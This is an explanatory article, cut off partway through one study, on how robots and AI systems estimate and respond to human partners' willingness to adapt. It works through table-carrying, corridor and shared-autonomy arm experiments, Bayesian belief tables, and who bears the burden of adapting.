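# How AI systems should treat partners who differ in willingness to adapt

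## What it means for a partner to be rigid or flexible

A person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can rotate it so that the robot faces either the door or the room, and the table fits through either way, but it doesn't move if they push in opposite directions. Some people switch as soon as they notice the clash and others keep pushing their own way, and a robot paired with a stranger has no advance information about which kind of person it is working with. The same difficulty arises whenever an AI system shares a job with a partner, whether that partner is a factory worker, another company's software or someone typing questions to a chatbot. The system needs a way to tell what kind of partner it has and a rule for who gives way, and that rule determines who bears the burden of adapting.

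### Conventions, rewards and best responses

The table comes from *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* by Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), who built several experiments around it. Each way of turning the table is a *convention*, meaning one of several ways to do a joint task that works only if both sides follow it. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from Lewis, who in 1969 described a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. The paper distinguishes conventions from the rules of a task. Everyone who plays basketball has to dribble, for example, but only a particular pair of friends has settled on a raised hand to mean "pass".

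Conventions are only partly arbitrary, because some work better than others. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines conventions by their results. Partners do well together if they share a convention and badly if they don't, and one pair may do better than another pair that uses a different convention. In the table example, the robot's forward sensor has a clear view of the exit only when the robot faces the door, so facing the door is safer, though a newcomer would have no reason to know it.

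Language models can also misunderstand each other's conventions. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave pairs of models a maze to solve by conversation, with a different half of the squares hidden from each. In one exchange between two copies of the same model, one copy wrote positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same under both readings, so nothing revealed the mismatch. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

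To compare ways of doing a task, designers attach a number to each outcome, called a *reward*, and the system picks the actions that it expects to earn the most. For a simulation of the table task, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, set the reward at 20 for leaving with the robot facing the door, 15 for leaving the other way round, and 0 for anything else. Boiled down to a single choice, the game looks like this:

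| | Person turns it so the robot faces the door | Person turns it the other way |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot turns to face the door** | 20 | 0 |
| **Robot turns the other way** | 0 | 15 |

A *best response* is the behaviour that earns the most, given what the other side does. If the person will certainly turn the table the worse way, the robot's best response is to do the same and earn 15. Usually the robot has only a *belief*, a probability it assigns to something it can't observe. Suppose it assigns probability p to the person choosing the door-facing way. Turning the table that way then earns 20p on average, and turning it the other way earns 15(1 − p). These are equal at p = 3/7, so the robot should choose the door-facing way whenever p is above about 43%.

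That sum treats the person's choice as already made, and people react. In the simulation every step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Against someone who would switch after one clash, holding out earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, which beats the 15 from going along at once. Against someone who will never switch, holding out earns nothing. So the robot needs a belief about how the person responds to disagreement as well as about their next move. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the general problem as

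$$\pi^{R*} \in \arg\max_{\pi^R} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R^R(x_t, a^R_t, a^H_t) \;\Big|\; \pi^R, \pi^H\Big]$$

Here π is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. R marks the robot's policy and H marks the human's. At each moment t, the situation is x and the two sides take actions a. The robot's policy should maximize the robot's total reward, averaged over all the human policies it considers likely. Designers can set this reward equal to the human's, so that the robot serves the person's preference, or let the two differ, in which case the robot may try to change what the person does.

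### Working with strangers

*Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with partners without having trained or agreed on plans together. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build a single agent that can work efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on tasks to which each can contribute. Their example is a cyclist who falls in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers with no common language run to help, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training.

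Stone and colleagues proposed comparing two agents by repeatedly drawing a team that can do the task, replacing a random member with each agent in turn, and recording the team's score. After many draws, the agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. If a teammate's strategy is fixed, the agent's job is simple in principle: learn the strategy and play the best response to it. They warned that the analysis becomes intricate, even in very simple games, once the teammate may be adapting too.

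The test measures only the team's score. If two teams score the same, an agent that adapts to its teammates gets the same result as one that leaves all the adapting to them.

Later research has mostly studied the easier case. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) observe that the teammates in such studies usually follow simple hand-written rules or trained policies that no longer change. Most studies also assume that all agents share one reward, although the definition of the problem allows each agent its own. Much of the published evidence therefore concerns partners who are rigid by design and who lose nothing of their own when the team adopts another agent's approach.

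### Measuring willingness to change

*Adaptability*, written α, is the probability that a partner switches to the way of working the AI has shown. In the table task, it applies at each disagreement. A *rigid partner*, with α = 0, keeps to one way of working whatever the AI does. A *flexible partner* changes in response to the AI, and one with α = 1 does so at once. Many people fall in between. Someone with α = 0.25 has a 42% chance (0.75³) of not having switched after three disagreements, in which case they have so far behaved exactly like a rigid partner.

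A single number can't fully describe a partner's flexibility, because a partner may be flexible about some conventions and rigid about the rest. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a kitchen where nearly every cook can chop and sauté but only a few can handle a specialised tool, so a newcomer will have more success reassigning some jobs than others.

Nor does α have to stay put. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, model a person and a robot carrying an object between obstacles, and they let the person's stubbornness φ grow with accumulated discomfort g:

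$$\phi(k) = \phi(0)\, e^{\,g(k)/\eta}$$

Discomfort builds up at each step k in which the pair moves away from the route the person probably wants, and η is the person's tolerance. Once φ passes 1, the robot follows the person for the rest of the trip. A person whose φ starts at 0.5 reaches 1 when the discomfort reaches about 0.7η. In this model, the robot's insistence turns a flexible partner into a rigid one. The exponential shape is an assumption carried over from earlier work on stubbornness, but it is plausible that people become less flexible after being overruled several times in a row.

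### Four reasons for not changing

People who worked with the robot on the table disagreed about why it refused to adapt. Nikolaidis and colleagues collected comments that it was probably unable to move backwards, that someone had programmed it that way, that it wanted to face the door, and that it was stubborn. A robot whose human partner will not turn the table also has to work out why, and there could be at least four different reasons.

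The partner may be *unwilling* to adapt. In a follow-up task, a person and the robot met in a corridor and had to pass on opposite sides. One participant who refused to switch wrote, "I tend to stick with my initial choices." Another had a strategy and wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

The partner may be *unable* to adapt. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, imagine a household robot whose human partner keeps leaving it the bulky objects. This could be a sensible division of labour, or the person could be physically unable to lift them. The two cases call for different plans, because a plan that gives the person an impossible action will fail. Their method represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, and an action has no effect if the partner lacks any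 capability it needs. Preferences then explain which of the feasible actions the partner picks. Machines can also be unable to adapt, as with old software that nobody can alter any longer.

Or the partner may *not know that a change is wanted*. Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the table task online with 151 people, each of whom saw one version of the robot. When it could only act, 60% of them came round to its way. When it could also ask aloud for the table to go the other way, all of them did. Most of the holdouts in the silent version were probably people who could have switched and would not have minded. (A spoken request also carries some pressure, and in an online game it costs only a click to obey, so lack of information may not explain the whole gap.)

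Finally, the partner may have *good reason to think their own way is better*. In another version of the same experiment, the robot said it thought it knew the best way of doing the task. 79% of participants switched, which was not reliably different from the 60% who switched with the silent robot. Several participants did not believe the claim, and one wondered whether the robot had been "programmed to oppose me". The robot was right, since the researchers had set the rewards, but participants could not check. Outside an experiment, the doubter may be right. A porter who has taken that table through that door before may know something about the hinge that the robot's sensors miss.

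A system that stores only α will record a value near zero in all four cases, and if it acts on that value it will give way in all four. Giving way is correct for the person who is unable to adapt, and designers can also build the task around what the person can do, as in ability-based design. It is also correct for the porter, but the system should revise its estimate of which way is better, or the same disagreement will recur with the next porter. With the person who did not know, giving way loses 5 points that the system could have gained with one sentence of explanation. The unwilling partner is the hard case because the robot's reward table doesn't specify how much weight a preference deserves. A system that always yields to refusal also gives people a reason to refuse, as the participant in the corridor had worked out.

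### Two settings in which fairness arises

Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, contrasts algorithms that make a one-time decision about each person, such as whether to grant a loan or a university place, with robots that keep distributing tools, help or attention for as long as a team works together. A similar distinction is useful for the question of who adapts, between a system that serves many people separately and one that works in a team whose members differ.

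A chatbot belongs to the separate kind because each user sees only their own conversations. A person who gets poor answers can't compare them with what others get, and may well conclude that the tool is bad or that they are bad at using it. Any pattern in who gets poor answers shows up only in records that cover many users, which the company usually holds.

People in a team can see each other being treated differently. Claure describes a robot supplying two workers, where sending everything to the more skilled one might raise output. An earlier experiment by Claure and co-authors, *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019), tested this with a cooperative version of Tetris in which the software limited how unevenly it could hand out the blocks, at rates of 25%, 33% or 50%. The allocation affected weaker players' trust in the system,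 while the team's overall performance may not have changed. Players' fairness ratings did not differ between the rates, so asking whether a split felt fair would have missed the effect on trust. When one team member will not or cannot change, a colleague may have to adjust instead of the machine.

### Learning from ratings, and two risks

Chatbots do much of their adapting during training, before any conversation starts. In the common method, people compare or score a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train a second model that predicts how a person would rate a new answer. They then adjust the chatbot, in many small steps, so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The predicted rating plays the same role as the 20 and the 15 in the table game. Besides ratings, *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists implicit signals, including which topics users pursue,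 when they rephrase a question and how long they stay. A *feedback-trained system* is any system whose behaviour developers adjust, by any method, to get better ratings or implicit signals from people.

While a chatbot adapts to its users, they also learn which phrasings get useful answers and how to work around its limits. When the chatbot then adapts to users who have already adapted to it, the two kinds of adaptation reinforce each other. One risk is that flexible partners may get better service because they do the adjusting. A user who never finds the phrasings that work would be using a system shaped by the habits of those who did.

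The opposite risk is that flexible partners may end up carrying the whole *burden of adapting*, meaning the effort, time and lost preferences that fall on whoever changes, because they allow it. This shows most clearly in robots that estimate a partner's adaptability, α, and act on it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a robotic arm that a person steers with a joystick. With α set to 0 and both goals assigned equal costs, the arm helps with whatever the user is reaching for. With α set to 1, it always goes to the goal that earns it the highest reward. If two users want the left-hand bottle equally badly, but the arm earns more reward for the right-hand one, the user who keeps pushing left gets the left bottle, while the one who goes along with the arm ends up with the right.

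When the person holding the table switches, the pair earns 20 points instead of 15. If the effort of switching or the preference given up outweighs those 5 extra points for that person, they are worse off despite the higher score. A reward that depends only on how the table left the room does not account for that loss.

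## Estimating from behaviour how willing a partner is to adapt

A robot carrying a table with a stranger can see which way the person pushes, but it can't observe α, the person's willingness to adapt. After a few pushes, it has to judge whether the person will switch to its direction if it keeps pushing that way. Nikolaidis and colleagues built the *Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model* to estimate α from those pushes.

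### From pushes to a probability

The model starts from *modes*. A mode is a way of doing the job that specifies what both partners do at every point. The table task has two modes. Mode A turns the table so that the robot faces the door, and mode B turns it the other way. Designers have to supply the list of modes, for example by hand or by grouping recordings of people doing the task.

At each step the person follows one mode and sees which one the robot follows. The model assumes that the person remembers only the last k steps, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon's argument that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Within that window, the model takes the mode that each side has used most often. If the two differ, the person's next move follows the robot's mode with probability α and their own with probability 1 − α. (The model also leaves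 a small probability for a random move that fits neither mode. The robot's belief about α stays the same when that happens.)

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer α from what the person did. It multiplies its belief in each value of α by the probability of that action if the value were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nikolaidis and colleagues allow five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in each. A person with α = 0.25 refuses to switch with probability 0.75, so after a refusal the robot multiplies 0.2 by 0.75 to get 0.15. Doing the same for all five values gives 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the second row below.

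| What the person has done | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Refused once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Refused twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Switched once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Refused, then switched | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

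The first clash doesn't count as a refusal to adapt, because the person hasn't yet seen what the robot is doing. The robot's estimate of their willingness to adapt stays the same until they push the same way again.

Two refusals are enough to put more than half of the belief on a partner who will never switch. The estimate moves this fast partly because the starting point treats someone who always gives in as just as likely as someone who never does. Because of the zeros in the table, one switch permanently rules out α = 0, so a person who once pressed the wrong button and then refused twenty times in a row would still have an estimate above 0.25.

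The accuracy of these estimates is hard to judge because nobody has an independent measure of a person's α. When 65 people passed the robot in a corridor, the average estimate was 0.85 for those who switched sides and 0.07 for those who didn't. But the robot computed those numbers from the same moves that define the two groups, so a large gap was guaranteed. Predicting new behaviour is a better test. In a further experiment with 58 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues used whether someone had adapted at the table to predict whether they would adapt in the corridor. The prediction was right 62.5% of the time and explained about 12% of the variation. At least in these two tasks, then, a partner's α is only a weak indicator of how willing they are to adapt in general.

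### How far back the person looks

The choice of k looks like a technical detail, but it decides what counts as a refusal. Suppose the person and the robot clash twice, then both give way at the same moment, and then the person goes back to their original way:

| Step | Person | Robot | Mean α if k = 1 | Mean α if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | B | A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
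| 3 | A | B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | A | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The two versions give different estimates at step 4. With k = 1, the model uses only step 3, where the person used A and the robot used B. The person's return to B counts as a switch to the robot's mode, so the estimate goes up. With k = 3, the person has mostly used B and the robot has mostly used A over the last three steps, so the same return to B counts as a refusal and the estimate goes down. The second reading is surely right, because the person tried the robot's mode once and then went back.

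Nikolaidis and colleagues ran into this in a pilot study with 30 people and k = 1. Most participants rated the robot highly, but some were strongly dissatisfied. In 23% of the runs, the person and the robot switched back and forth, like pedestrians who keep stepping the same way on a narrow pavement, and the robot mistook insistent people for adaptable ones. The researchers used k = 3 in the main experiment because it described people's behaviour in this task accurately.

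A longer memory makes planning harder, because the number of histories the robot has to plan for grows exponentially with k. It also makes the robot slower to detect a real change of mind, because the robot averages over a longer past. The right value of k also varies by task. In the joystick task of *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, k = 1 was enough, because most people who changed their minds were reacting to the arm's latest move. Designers have to find k by testing the system with people, and if they set it too low, the robot overrides the preferences of those who feel most strongly.

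### When the goal is uncertain too

In the table task, every push reveals the person's mode. Joystick input is less informative, because someone steering a robotic arm towards one of two bottles may overshoot or push the wrong way by mistake, and a push straight ahead fits both bottles equally well. The robot has to estimate which bottle the person wants and the person's α together.

If the arm has no information about which bottle the person wants and moves clearly to the right, and the person then pushes right, there are two possible explanations. The person may have wanted the left bottle and switched, which is evidence of a high α, or may have wanted the right bottle all along, in which case the push reveals nothing about α. Weighing both possibilities on the five-value grid gives a mean α of 0.58. If the robot had first assumed that the person wanted the left bottle and only then updated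 α, the same push would have given 0.75.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* therefore keeps a single belief b(α, m) over every combination of adaptability and mode, and updates it after each input:

$$b'(\alpha, m') \;\propto\; P(a_H \mid m') \sum_{m} P(m' \mid m, \alpha, a_R)\; b(\alpha, m)$$

The sum gives the probability that the person is now in mode m′, given the mode m they may have been in before, their α, and the arm's last movement a_R. The factor in front is the probability that someone in mode m′ gives the joystick input a_H, which accounts for overshoots and slips. If the person is known to have started out wanting the left bottle, but one input in five goes the wrong way, a push to the right raises the mean α to 0.65, compared with 0.75 if inputs were always correct.

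The prediction step also allows for moves that don't show the person which bottle the arm is heading for. When the arm moves straight ahead, the person is modelled as giving each bottle a 50% chance. Failing to switch after such a move is weak evidence of rigidity, so it lowers the mean α only to 0.42, compared with 0.25 after an unmistakable move.

This kind of caution takes time, and the delay can prevent the rigid partner from getting the outcome they wanted. In simulations, users with α = 0 sometimes pushed straight ahead for the first few steps. By the time the robot inferred that they would never switch, its arm was so close to the robot's preferred bottle that it went on to take it.

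### Other things to estimate

Later methods estimate other properties of the partner instead of α. *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (Schneider, Straky and colleagues, 2024) estimates stubbornness from how hard a person pushes. Mahmud and colleagues predict it from accumulated discomfort. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts partners by the strategy they seem to follow, and Tisnikar and colleagues estimate what a partner is able to do.

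| Method | What it observes | What it outputs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Force on the robot, and the robot's resulting movement | A continuous stubbornness value | Simulation with a scripted force |
| Mahmud and colleagues | The team's route, set against a model of the routes people prefer | Stubbornness over time, and the moment the person takes the lead | 20 people judged pictures and videos; teamwork in simulation only |
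| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | The partner's next action, compared with each strategy's prediction | A weight for each strategy | Simulated partners and 119 people online |
| Tisnikar and colleagues | Both partners' movements over whole tasks | A yes-or-no list of capabilities | Simulated partners; recordings of 15 people, analysed afterwards |

**Force.** Schneider and colleagues consider a robot that walks a patient to an examination room. They estimate the patient's stubbornness by multiplying the sideways force, as a fraction of a set maximum, by a factor that depends on the gap between the movement the patient wanted and the one the robot made. In the simulation, the patient pushes with 3, then 4, then 5 newtons to avoid a puddle. The estimated stubbornness settles at about 0.33, 0.44 and 0.5, and the robot gives up more of its own route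 each time.

Schneider and colleagues assume that people grow more stubborn as the robot departs further from what they want, but the second factor in the formula gets smaller as that gap grows. They explain the resulting dip in the simulation by arguing that someone who accepts a gap without pushing harder is being slightly compliant. Both ideas are plausible, and only data from people could decide between them, because the simulated force follows a script and doesn't respond to the robot. Schneider and colleagues describe a validation study as pending, and they question whether one force can reveal both where a person wants to go and how much they care. A frail patient pushing with all their strength may produce only 3 newtons, and the formula would rate them as easy-going.

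The part of Mahmud and colleagues' model that predicts which route a person wants was reasonably accurate. Twenty people looked at pictures of obstacle courses and estimated how likely they were to choose each of four routes. On a course that the researchers had held out for testing, the predictions were within about 5 percentage points of the average answers.

The stubbornness estimate is less well supported. The same number of people watched videos of a route unfolding and indicated when they would stop following the robot, and the researchers calculated each person's tolerance η from that moment. But a single stopping time can't separate tolerance from initial stubbornness. If someone stops when their discomfort reaches 7, their η is about 10 if their stubbornness started at 0.5, and about 31 if it started at 0.8. Several stopping times from the same person could separate the two. During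 the task, the robot also raises its estimate of the person's stubbornness according to the route taken, and never checks it against the person's reactions. The estimate is useful for forecasting when people lose patience, but it can't distinguish someone who is annoyed from someone who is enjoying the detour.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver dishes within a time limit. A neural network compresses recordings of many simulated players into points in an abstract space, and a clustering method groups the points into strategies. When the system plays with a new partner, it predicts the partner's next action under each strategy and gives less weight to strategies whose predictions are poor.

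After each action, the method also redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all the strategies. This keeps every strategy's weight above zero, whereas in the five-value grid one slip rules out a value for good. When the researchers swapped in a different partner halfway through a game, a version without this step failed to update its belief and scored worse in the second half. With people, the full method earned higher team scores than two comparison agents, although it was trained without human data.

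Of the four methods, this one has the best evidence from live interaction with people, but it doesn't measure willingness. A cook who always chops onions might gladly stop or might refuse, and the method can't distinguish the two until something gives the cook a reason to stop.

Tisnikar and colleagues' method estimates a partner's capabilities by drawing 500 possible lists of what the partner can and can't do. For each list, it simulates how two sensible partners would do the job, then keeps the lists whose simulated run resembles what happened. In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimate was almost perfect after five tasks.

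People's capabilities were harder to infer. The 15 participants played a version of Overcooked in which the software blocked certain actions, so the researchers knew the right answers, which they don't in studies of α. The original method compared each recording with a single ideal run and often found no match, because people don't play the way planning software does. It got between 46% and 75% of the ten capabilities wrong, depending on which actions were blocked. A version that compared each recording with up to 50 varied runs cut this to between 27% and 39%, a large improvement but still a poor basis for deciding what somebody can do. For players who couldn't handle the three vegetables, the improved method's error was about 29%, compared with 30% from assuming that they could do everything.

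### One refusal, several causes

All of these methods infer a hidden quantity from behaviour, but a refusal to switch can have several hidden causes. In the table task, a person will keep pushing the same way whether they are unwilling to turn the table the other way, are unable to, or haven't noticed that the robot wants them to. Bayes' rule shifts belief only towards causes that make the observed behaviour more probable, and these three make it equally probable. If the robot starts with a third of its belief on each cause, it will still have a third on each after ten refusals.

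*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same observations but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the observations must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. The two actions' probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. By the same reasoning, if three causes produce the same observations but call for three different responses, the error rate is at least two-thirds for at least one of them.

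The proof requires the observations to be *exactly* the same, but they often differ if the robot sees the partner in more than one situation. A person who can't lift heavy things will leave all the heavy objects and take the light ones, whereas a person who dislikes the kitchen will avoid light objects there too. Tisnikar and colleagues can learn from watching because of such differences. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) also estimates a robot's limitations partly from how a second agent works around them, much as a new employee might guess that a colleague has a bad back because someone else always fetches the boxes.

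Varied situations don't remove the problem, though. Tisnikar and colleagues found that knowing a simulated partner's capabilities often wasn't enough to predict its actions in the kitchen, because many plans were equally good. They leave estimating capabilities and preferences together to future work.

In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) found that wrong assumptions about a person's skill led to wrong conclusions about their preferences. A robot that mistakes a beginner for an expert will treat clumsy movements as deliberate choices. Estimating skill and preferences together recovered what people wanted even when they lacked the skill to show it.

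Lack of knowledge has a similar effect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models people who may not know all their options or may act against their own long-term preferences. In one test, 50 people watched a character make several trips and judged whether it preferred a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. Of these, 54% chose the café, and the model gave the café a 59% probability. A figure near 50% is the right output when behaviour is ambiguous. A robot with a single value for α can be unsure how rigid its partner is, but it can't represent uncertainty about why the partner is rigid.

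### Mistaking behaviour for a message

A person may also push to tell the robot something. One participant in the corridor task stood their ground because they expected the robot to change. A robot might reasonably look for such signals, and Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when it sees signals the person didn't intend.

In their example, a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows the pavement is allowed, and it sees a person take the pavement. A *literal* person is just trying to get somewhere, and would take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed. A robot that assumes a literal person and starts with even odds therefore puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. A *pedagogic* person is trying to teach the robot, and would have walked on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that assumes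 a pedagogic person therefore concludes that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person was just walking.

The opposite mistake also loses information, but Milli and Dragan proved that it can't be worse. Call a robot literal or pedagogic according to the kind of person it assumes, and suppose that it responds optimally to that kind. If the person and the robot share one payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

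| Person | Robot | Why this pair does at least as well as the next one down |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | This robot is the best response to someone who is teaching |
| Pedagogic | Literal | A teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't teaching |
| Literal | Literal | This robot is the best response to someone who isn't teaching |
| Literal | Pedagogic | (last place) |

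So wrongly assuming that a person is teaching, the bottom row, is never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't, the second row.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had crossed grids of coloured tiles, some just to earn points and others also to show a learner which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot even with the people who were trying to teach. Part of the reason is that 30% of those people behaved more like someone just crossing the grid. In a simulation with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which doesn't account for the whole shortfall.

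A more realistic model of people didn't help here, and Milli and Dragan show that it can even hurt. They constructed a set of nine observations and two models, one of which gave the observations four times the probability that the other did. But when the models were used to infer the hidden causes of the observations, the better predictor gave the correct set of causes a probability of 0.125, while the worse one gave it 0.148. Similarly, an estimator of α could get better at predicting whether people will switch while getting worse at inferring why.

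The proof covers only cases where both sides want the same outcome. The ranking may not hold when a person holds out for their preferred side of the corridor, because they are signalling in their own interest. For a robot that has just met someone, the literal assumption still looks like the safer default, since a repeated push is weak evidence of a strong preference until other evidence supports it.

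### Evidence that could separate the causes

The simplest way to get more evidence is to ask. After the corridor task, Nikolaidis and colleagues asked people why they had kept or changed sides. Of those who had adapted at the table but refused in the corridor, 29% said they were already on the correct side, because people should walk on the right. The model had scored them in the same way as people who were merely stubborn. If the robot had asked, it would have learned that it was breaking a rule these people were following.

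Explaining a request can also change a partner's answer. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot estimated how likely a person was to help with the next step. After the person refused twice, the estimate fell to 0.05. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. If the robot had acted on the 0.05, it would have stopped asking someone who was prepared to help. This was one person in one session, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen.

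Changing the input method tests whether a partner is unable to adapt rather than unwilling. Someone who can't hold a joystick to the right looks like someone who insists on the left-hand bottle. With buttons or spoken commands, the first person can choose the right-hand bottle, but the second still won't.

Each of these helps because the causes predict different responses to it. With some made-up but reasonable numbers, the arithmetic looks like this:

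| Cause of the refusals | Chance of switching after a spoken request | Chance of switching with different controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | 20% | 10% |
| Unable | 5% | 80% |
| Hadn't noticed | 90% | 10% |

Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of one third to each possible reason a person hasn't switched, namely that they hadn't noticed, are unwilling or are unable. The robot asks aloud, and the person still doesn't switch. The probability of "hadn't noticed" drops to 5%, while "unwilling" is at 43% and "unable" at 51%, so the request has nearly ruled out the first cause but barely separated the other two. The robot then offers different controls, and the person switches, which raises "unable" to 89%. An estimator that tracked only α would record that a rigid partner had become flexible, and the robot might return the person to the joystick for the next job.

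## Deciding when to lead, when to follow and when to test

A robot needs more than an estimate of α to decide what to do. After one refusal, the mean estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but the robot still has to choose between pushing its own way again and going along with the person. The right choice depends on how much better its own way is, how bad another clash would be, and what the robot would learn from that clash.

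### Planning with a hidden α

Nikolaidis and colleagues model the table task as a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and earn rewards. "Mixed observability" means that the robot sees part of the state and keeps a belief about the rest. Here the robot sees the table's angle and which way of turning it each side followed over the last three steps, which makes 734 combinations. It can't see α, which has five possible values, so there are 3,670 states in total.

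Before the task, a planning program works out, to a close approximation, which action has the highest average reward for each visible state and belief about α. During the task, the robot takes the planned action, observes the person's response, updates its belief and takes the next action. Every push can therefore both move the table and reveal something about α.

A *probe* is an action taken partly to learn how the partner will react. Designers don't have to program probes separately, because the plan includes one wherever the information helps the task more than getting it harms the task. Probes can look odd. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a job with several stages, the robot might disagree with a person who is doing a stage perfectly well, simply because disagreement does much less harm at that stage than it would later.

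### What a disagreement costs

The robot loses time when it and the person disagree over how to move the table. With the joystick-controlled arm, however, only the arm's own movements affect the task, so a planner designed only to complete the task would ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* therefore adds a penalty for disagreement. The arm earns 11 for reaching the bottle it rates higher and 10 for reaching the one the person wants, and it loses 0.32 for each step in which it heads for a different bottle from the person.

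In a simplified case, the person wants the left bottle, the arm rates the right one higher, and each side reads the other's movements correctly. The arm also knows α, the probability that the person switches after each step of disagreement. The disagreement then lasts 1/α steps on average, for an expected loss of 0.32/α. The arm gains 11 − 10 = 1 at the end, so insisting is worthwhile when 0.32/α is below 1, that is, when α is above 0.32.

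If the arm doesn't know α and starts with equal belief in the five values, each probe costs 0.32 and wins 1 with a probability equal to the mean:

| What the person has done | Mean α | Expected gain from one more probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 |
| Refused once | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.32 = −0.07 |
| Refused twice | 0.17 | 0.17 − 0.32 = −0.15 |

Each refusal lowers the mean further, so a longer run of probes can't recover the loss. The best plan is to probe once and then yield. Even the first probe is worth making only because the arm can stop afterwards, since an arm committed to insisting would push forever against someone with α = 0.

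This plan gives up on some people too early. It is worth insisting with someone whose α is 0.5, but half of such people refuse the first probe, and the arm then fetches their bottle. If the arm knew everyone's α in advance, it would earn about 0.14 more per person on average.

The designers choose the size of the penalty, which largely determines how persistent the arm is. With a penalty of 0.64, it would never probe, and everyone would get the bottle they asked for. At 0.10, it would persist through four refusals, and with no penalty it would never yield.

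The real plan is more complicated because later rewards count for less than earlier ones, joystick input is noisy, and the arm gets closer to one bottle or the other as it moves. The penalty also depends on how the person is likely to read the arm's movement, so an ambiguous step straight ahead carries only half the penalty (0.16). The arm has to move forward anyway, and in Nikolaidis and colleagues' example, it starts by going straight ahead to see what the person does with the joystick.

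The table game has no penalty for disagreement, but the answer is nearly the same because delay shrinks the reward. The robot gets 18 if it probes and the person switches, 13.5 if the person refuses and it then yields, and 15 if it yields at once. Probing has the higher expected reward when α is above one third, so this robot should also probe once and then yield if the person refuses.

### Testing the plan with people

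Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the planning robot online with 69 people, who watched videos of the table and clicked to turn it. They kept only people who had said they preferred the worse way of turning it, and encouraged that choice by starting the table at an angle that made the worse exit position look closer. Each person worked with one of three robots: one that never yielded, one that used the plan described above, and one that learned the person's preference through *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot swap roles for a practice round, and then followed it.

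Of the people who worked with the planning robot, 57% turned the table the better way, compared with 26% of those who had cross-trained. Everyone who worked with the robot that never yielded switched, because they could not finish otherwise. People rated the planning robot as more trustworthy than the unyielding one, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The two groups did not differ reliably in satisfaction. A fifth of those who worked with the unyielding robot criticized it, for example as "poorly designed".

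Fifty-one people did the experiment with the arm in person. Each participant first chose which of two bottles to pick up, and the researchers then made the other bottle the one worth 11. Everyone did the task three times.

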